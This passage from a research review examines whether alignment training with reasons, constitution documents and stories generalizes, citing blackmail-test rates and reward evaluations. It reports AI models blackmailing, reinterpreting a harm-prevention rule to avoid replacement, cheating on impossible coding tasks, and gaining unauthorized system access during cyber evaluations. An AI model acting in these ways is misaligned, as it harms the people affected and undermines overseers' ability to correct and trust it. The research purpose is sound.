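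The audit included the model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies. Its training answers apparently contained the ethical discussion. If so, adding reasons was enough to pass the test but not to improve behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on near-copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

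Advice may generalize better because it teaches ethics in the abstract, but the advice dataset also had better answers. After the model drafted each answer, another copy of Claude rewrote it with the relevant part of Claude's constitution in view. Without this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for near-copies whose answers were rewritten in the same way, so the effects of changing the situation and improving the answers are hard to separate.

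### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents, then on a small, general set of conversations. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AI systems that behave well, including narration of how the character reaches a decision. None of the stories targeted blackmail.

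The best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice data produced a larger reduction, but the starting models and tests differed, so the results aren't comparable. Larger sets of documents worked better, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team is unsure why the stories help, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would work as well.

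Among the team's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that the documents affected behavior as well as memory. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this difference still appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character the documents describe.

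The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, with small models that had trained on the documents starting ahead of a baseline and staying ahead. This was a favorable test because the team chose training tasks that targeted harmlessness. Unrelated training can be more damaging. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from documents meant to teach values disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training.

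### Documents and conversations together

Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, used the email-agent test to study midtraining on a more serious specification. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers first trained the models on documents about this specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it. None of the conversations involved tools or a threat of replacement.

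The table compares this with a stronger version of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the example answers include written reasoning about the specification.

| Training | Misaligned choices, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned choices, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also worked better than training on the conversations that included it. So the models could learn something useful about the reasons for a behaviour from documents, without examples of the reasoning.

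However, more conversations can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With the largest sets of reasoned conversations, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. On this test, the documents mostly reduced the number of conversations needed, though a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

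### Rules, reasons and subrules

A specification can give a model instructions alone or instructions with the reasons for them. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation, and OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. A model that understands the purpose of a rule may work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention, while detailed rules may leave the model less room to choose a convenient interpretation.

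Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was about as long as the second. The amounts of training data were also equal. Both longer specifications led to fewer misaligned choices than the rules alone.

They differed most clearly in what the team calls policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For example, a model told to prevent harm might argue that its replacement would be less careful, so the rule requires it to stay in operation.

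| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons have an advantage here, because someone who knows what a rule is for can see that the clever reading defeats its purpose. But subrules also helped, and they add coverage more than explanation. A good explanation may also add coverage by describing cases that the bare rule leaves out. Five rules and one family of tests can't show which approach is better in general.

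### OpenAI's two results

In the midtraining experiment from the previous section, OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI systems did not consistently improve results on realistic tests, such as those for scheming and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. Blackmail was an exception. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did substantially better than the one with no extra documents.

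If even stories about misbehaving AI systems can reduce blackmail, a lower blackmail rate in Anthropic's results is weak evidence that a model has learned good reasons.

The negative result is also limited because no safety training followed the documents. Li and colleagues found their largest effects when they combined documents with suitable conversations.

A second study from the company was more encouraging about training on examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They trained a model with 5% of its reinforcement learning devoted to these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount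 of ordinary training.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three. When the conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

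In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original rewards improved seven. Covering the right situations was therefore not enough, because the most obliging answer in these hard cases might be false or dangerous. The conversations could distinguish helpfulness from the intended traits only if the reward favored the right answer.

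Some of the gain may come from the new model being more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the team looked only at cases where neither model refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data rather than artificial tests, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

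### How reasons might work

These experiments support two accounts of why reasons help. The first is that a reason identifies the intended value. Many values could lead a model to turn down blackmail, including a dislike of that particular crime, but an explanation that mentions legitimate oversight points to one that also applies to sabotage and leaks. The second is that explanations and documents are simply more training data, which covers more situations and includes more examples that distinguish the intended value from others.

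The two accounts overlap, because an explanation can itself be an example that distinguishes between values, even when the action it accompanies does not. Suppose two candidate values make a refusal equally probable. Training on bare refusals then leaves the odds between the values unchanged, however many refusals there are. But if a refusal comes with a 100-token explanation, and the intended value makes each token 5% more probable than the other value does, the explanation multiplies the odds in favor of the intended value by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

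But the calculation does not count against a third candidate, "give the approved explanation, and act as before", which predicts the explanation just as well as the intended value does. Only examples of conduct can count against it. The dispatchers that endorsed the Charter while choosing the cheapest crew show that it is possible to endorse a value without acting on it.

The accounts lead to different predictions about situations far from the training data. If a model has learned the reason, it should behave well wherever the reason applies, whereas if the data mainly adds coverage, behaviour should get worse the more a situation differs from those in the data. The advice dataset is the best evidence for the first prediction, since it improved results on both the test and the audit without placing the assistant in a dilemma. The policy-misuse results also support the first prediction, though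 less strongly.

Several other findings fit the second prediction better. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to a gap in coverage. They also found that harmlessness training improved test results slightly faster when they gave the model unneeded tools and more varied instructions, though neither change added any explanation of ethics. Jagadeesh and colleagues obtained broad improvements from rewarded examples without a stage of explanatory documents. Baines and colleagues found that documents helped less with undemonstrated rules after they removed the worked cases. They consider their setup analogous to Anthropic's because in both, the documents are meant to extend a character to situations that fine-tuning leaves out.

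The evidence so far favors a modest version of the first account. Reasons seem to make each example more informative, especially about how to interpret a rule. Nobody has shown that they can replace examples when developers don't know how to demonstrate the right behaviour. A direct test would compare explanations with an equal amount of text describing further cases, rewrite both to the same standard, and measure the results on a held-out audit. Li and colleagues' comparison of reasons and subrules comes closest, but it used the email-agent test rather than a held-out audit.

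### Whether alignment generalizes like capability

A model that solves problems well in training usually solves them fairly well elsewhere. Some alignment researchers argue, for two main reasons, that good values won't carry over in the same way.

Almost any training task rewards capability, even if the task contains mistakes. A coding exercise with a faulty grader still teaches programming, and even cheating the grader takes skill. Training values requires more precise feedback. If the grader rewards cheating, or if judges prefer flattery, training favors a value slightly different from the intended one, and a model with exactly the intended value will score worse.

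The second reason is that, after training, a model may not correct a flaw in its values even if it can correct a factual error. If a capable model has learned a wrong rule about leap years, its programs will give wrong dates, and it can notice and correct the rule because the error interferes with whatever it is trying to do. But if it has learned to care about users and also to make them dependent on it, that tendency won't make its programs fail. The model may notice the tendency, but whether it tries to change it depends on the values it already has.

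The strongest reply in these studies comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who suggest that aligned behaviour may be "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few broad traits account for much of what different evaluations measure. If so, training would not have to get every value right separately, and rewarding honesty about medical evidence could also reduce cheating on code. Their health-only experiment is good evidence for some connection of this kind.

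The evidence from existing models is weaker. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107. A single underlying factor explained only 28% of the variation, though this was more than the 15–21% expected by chance. Later models also tend to have had better safety training of every kind, which could make scores rise together without any common trait.

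One can also question the contrast between values and leap years, because pretraining text contains a great deal of evidence about what people value, and a constitution gives a model an external standard for its conduct. A model that wanted to follow the constitution could correct its lapses, much as it corrects its programs. The argument allows for this, provided that developers first instil this wish strongly enough to prevail over other motives. The experiments above have only begun to test whether documents can do so.

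Anthropic's researchers differ on how well alignment training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it can generalize well if it teaches principles and uses varied, high-quality data. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true if the successful methods are exceptions, but Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to treat those methods as typical.

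Recent incidents support the warning. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. That summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how they behave in ordinary use. Still, the willingness to do harm is close to what the blackmail test was supposed to detect.

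In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who contributed to the Anthropic study, judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Most of the evidence for generalization comes from behaviour that people or other models can recognize as bad, such as blackmail or fabricated data. The argument about capability is most troubling where the evaluator can't recognize bad behaviour and unknowingly rewards the wrong value. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged it to.
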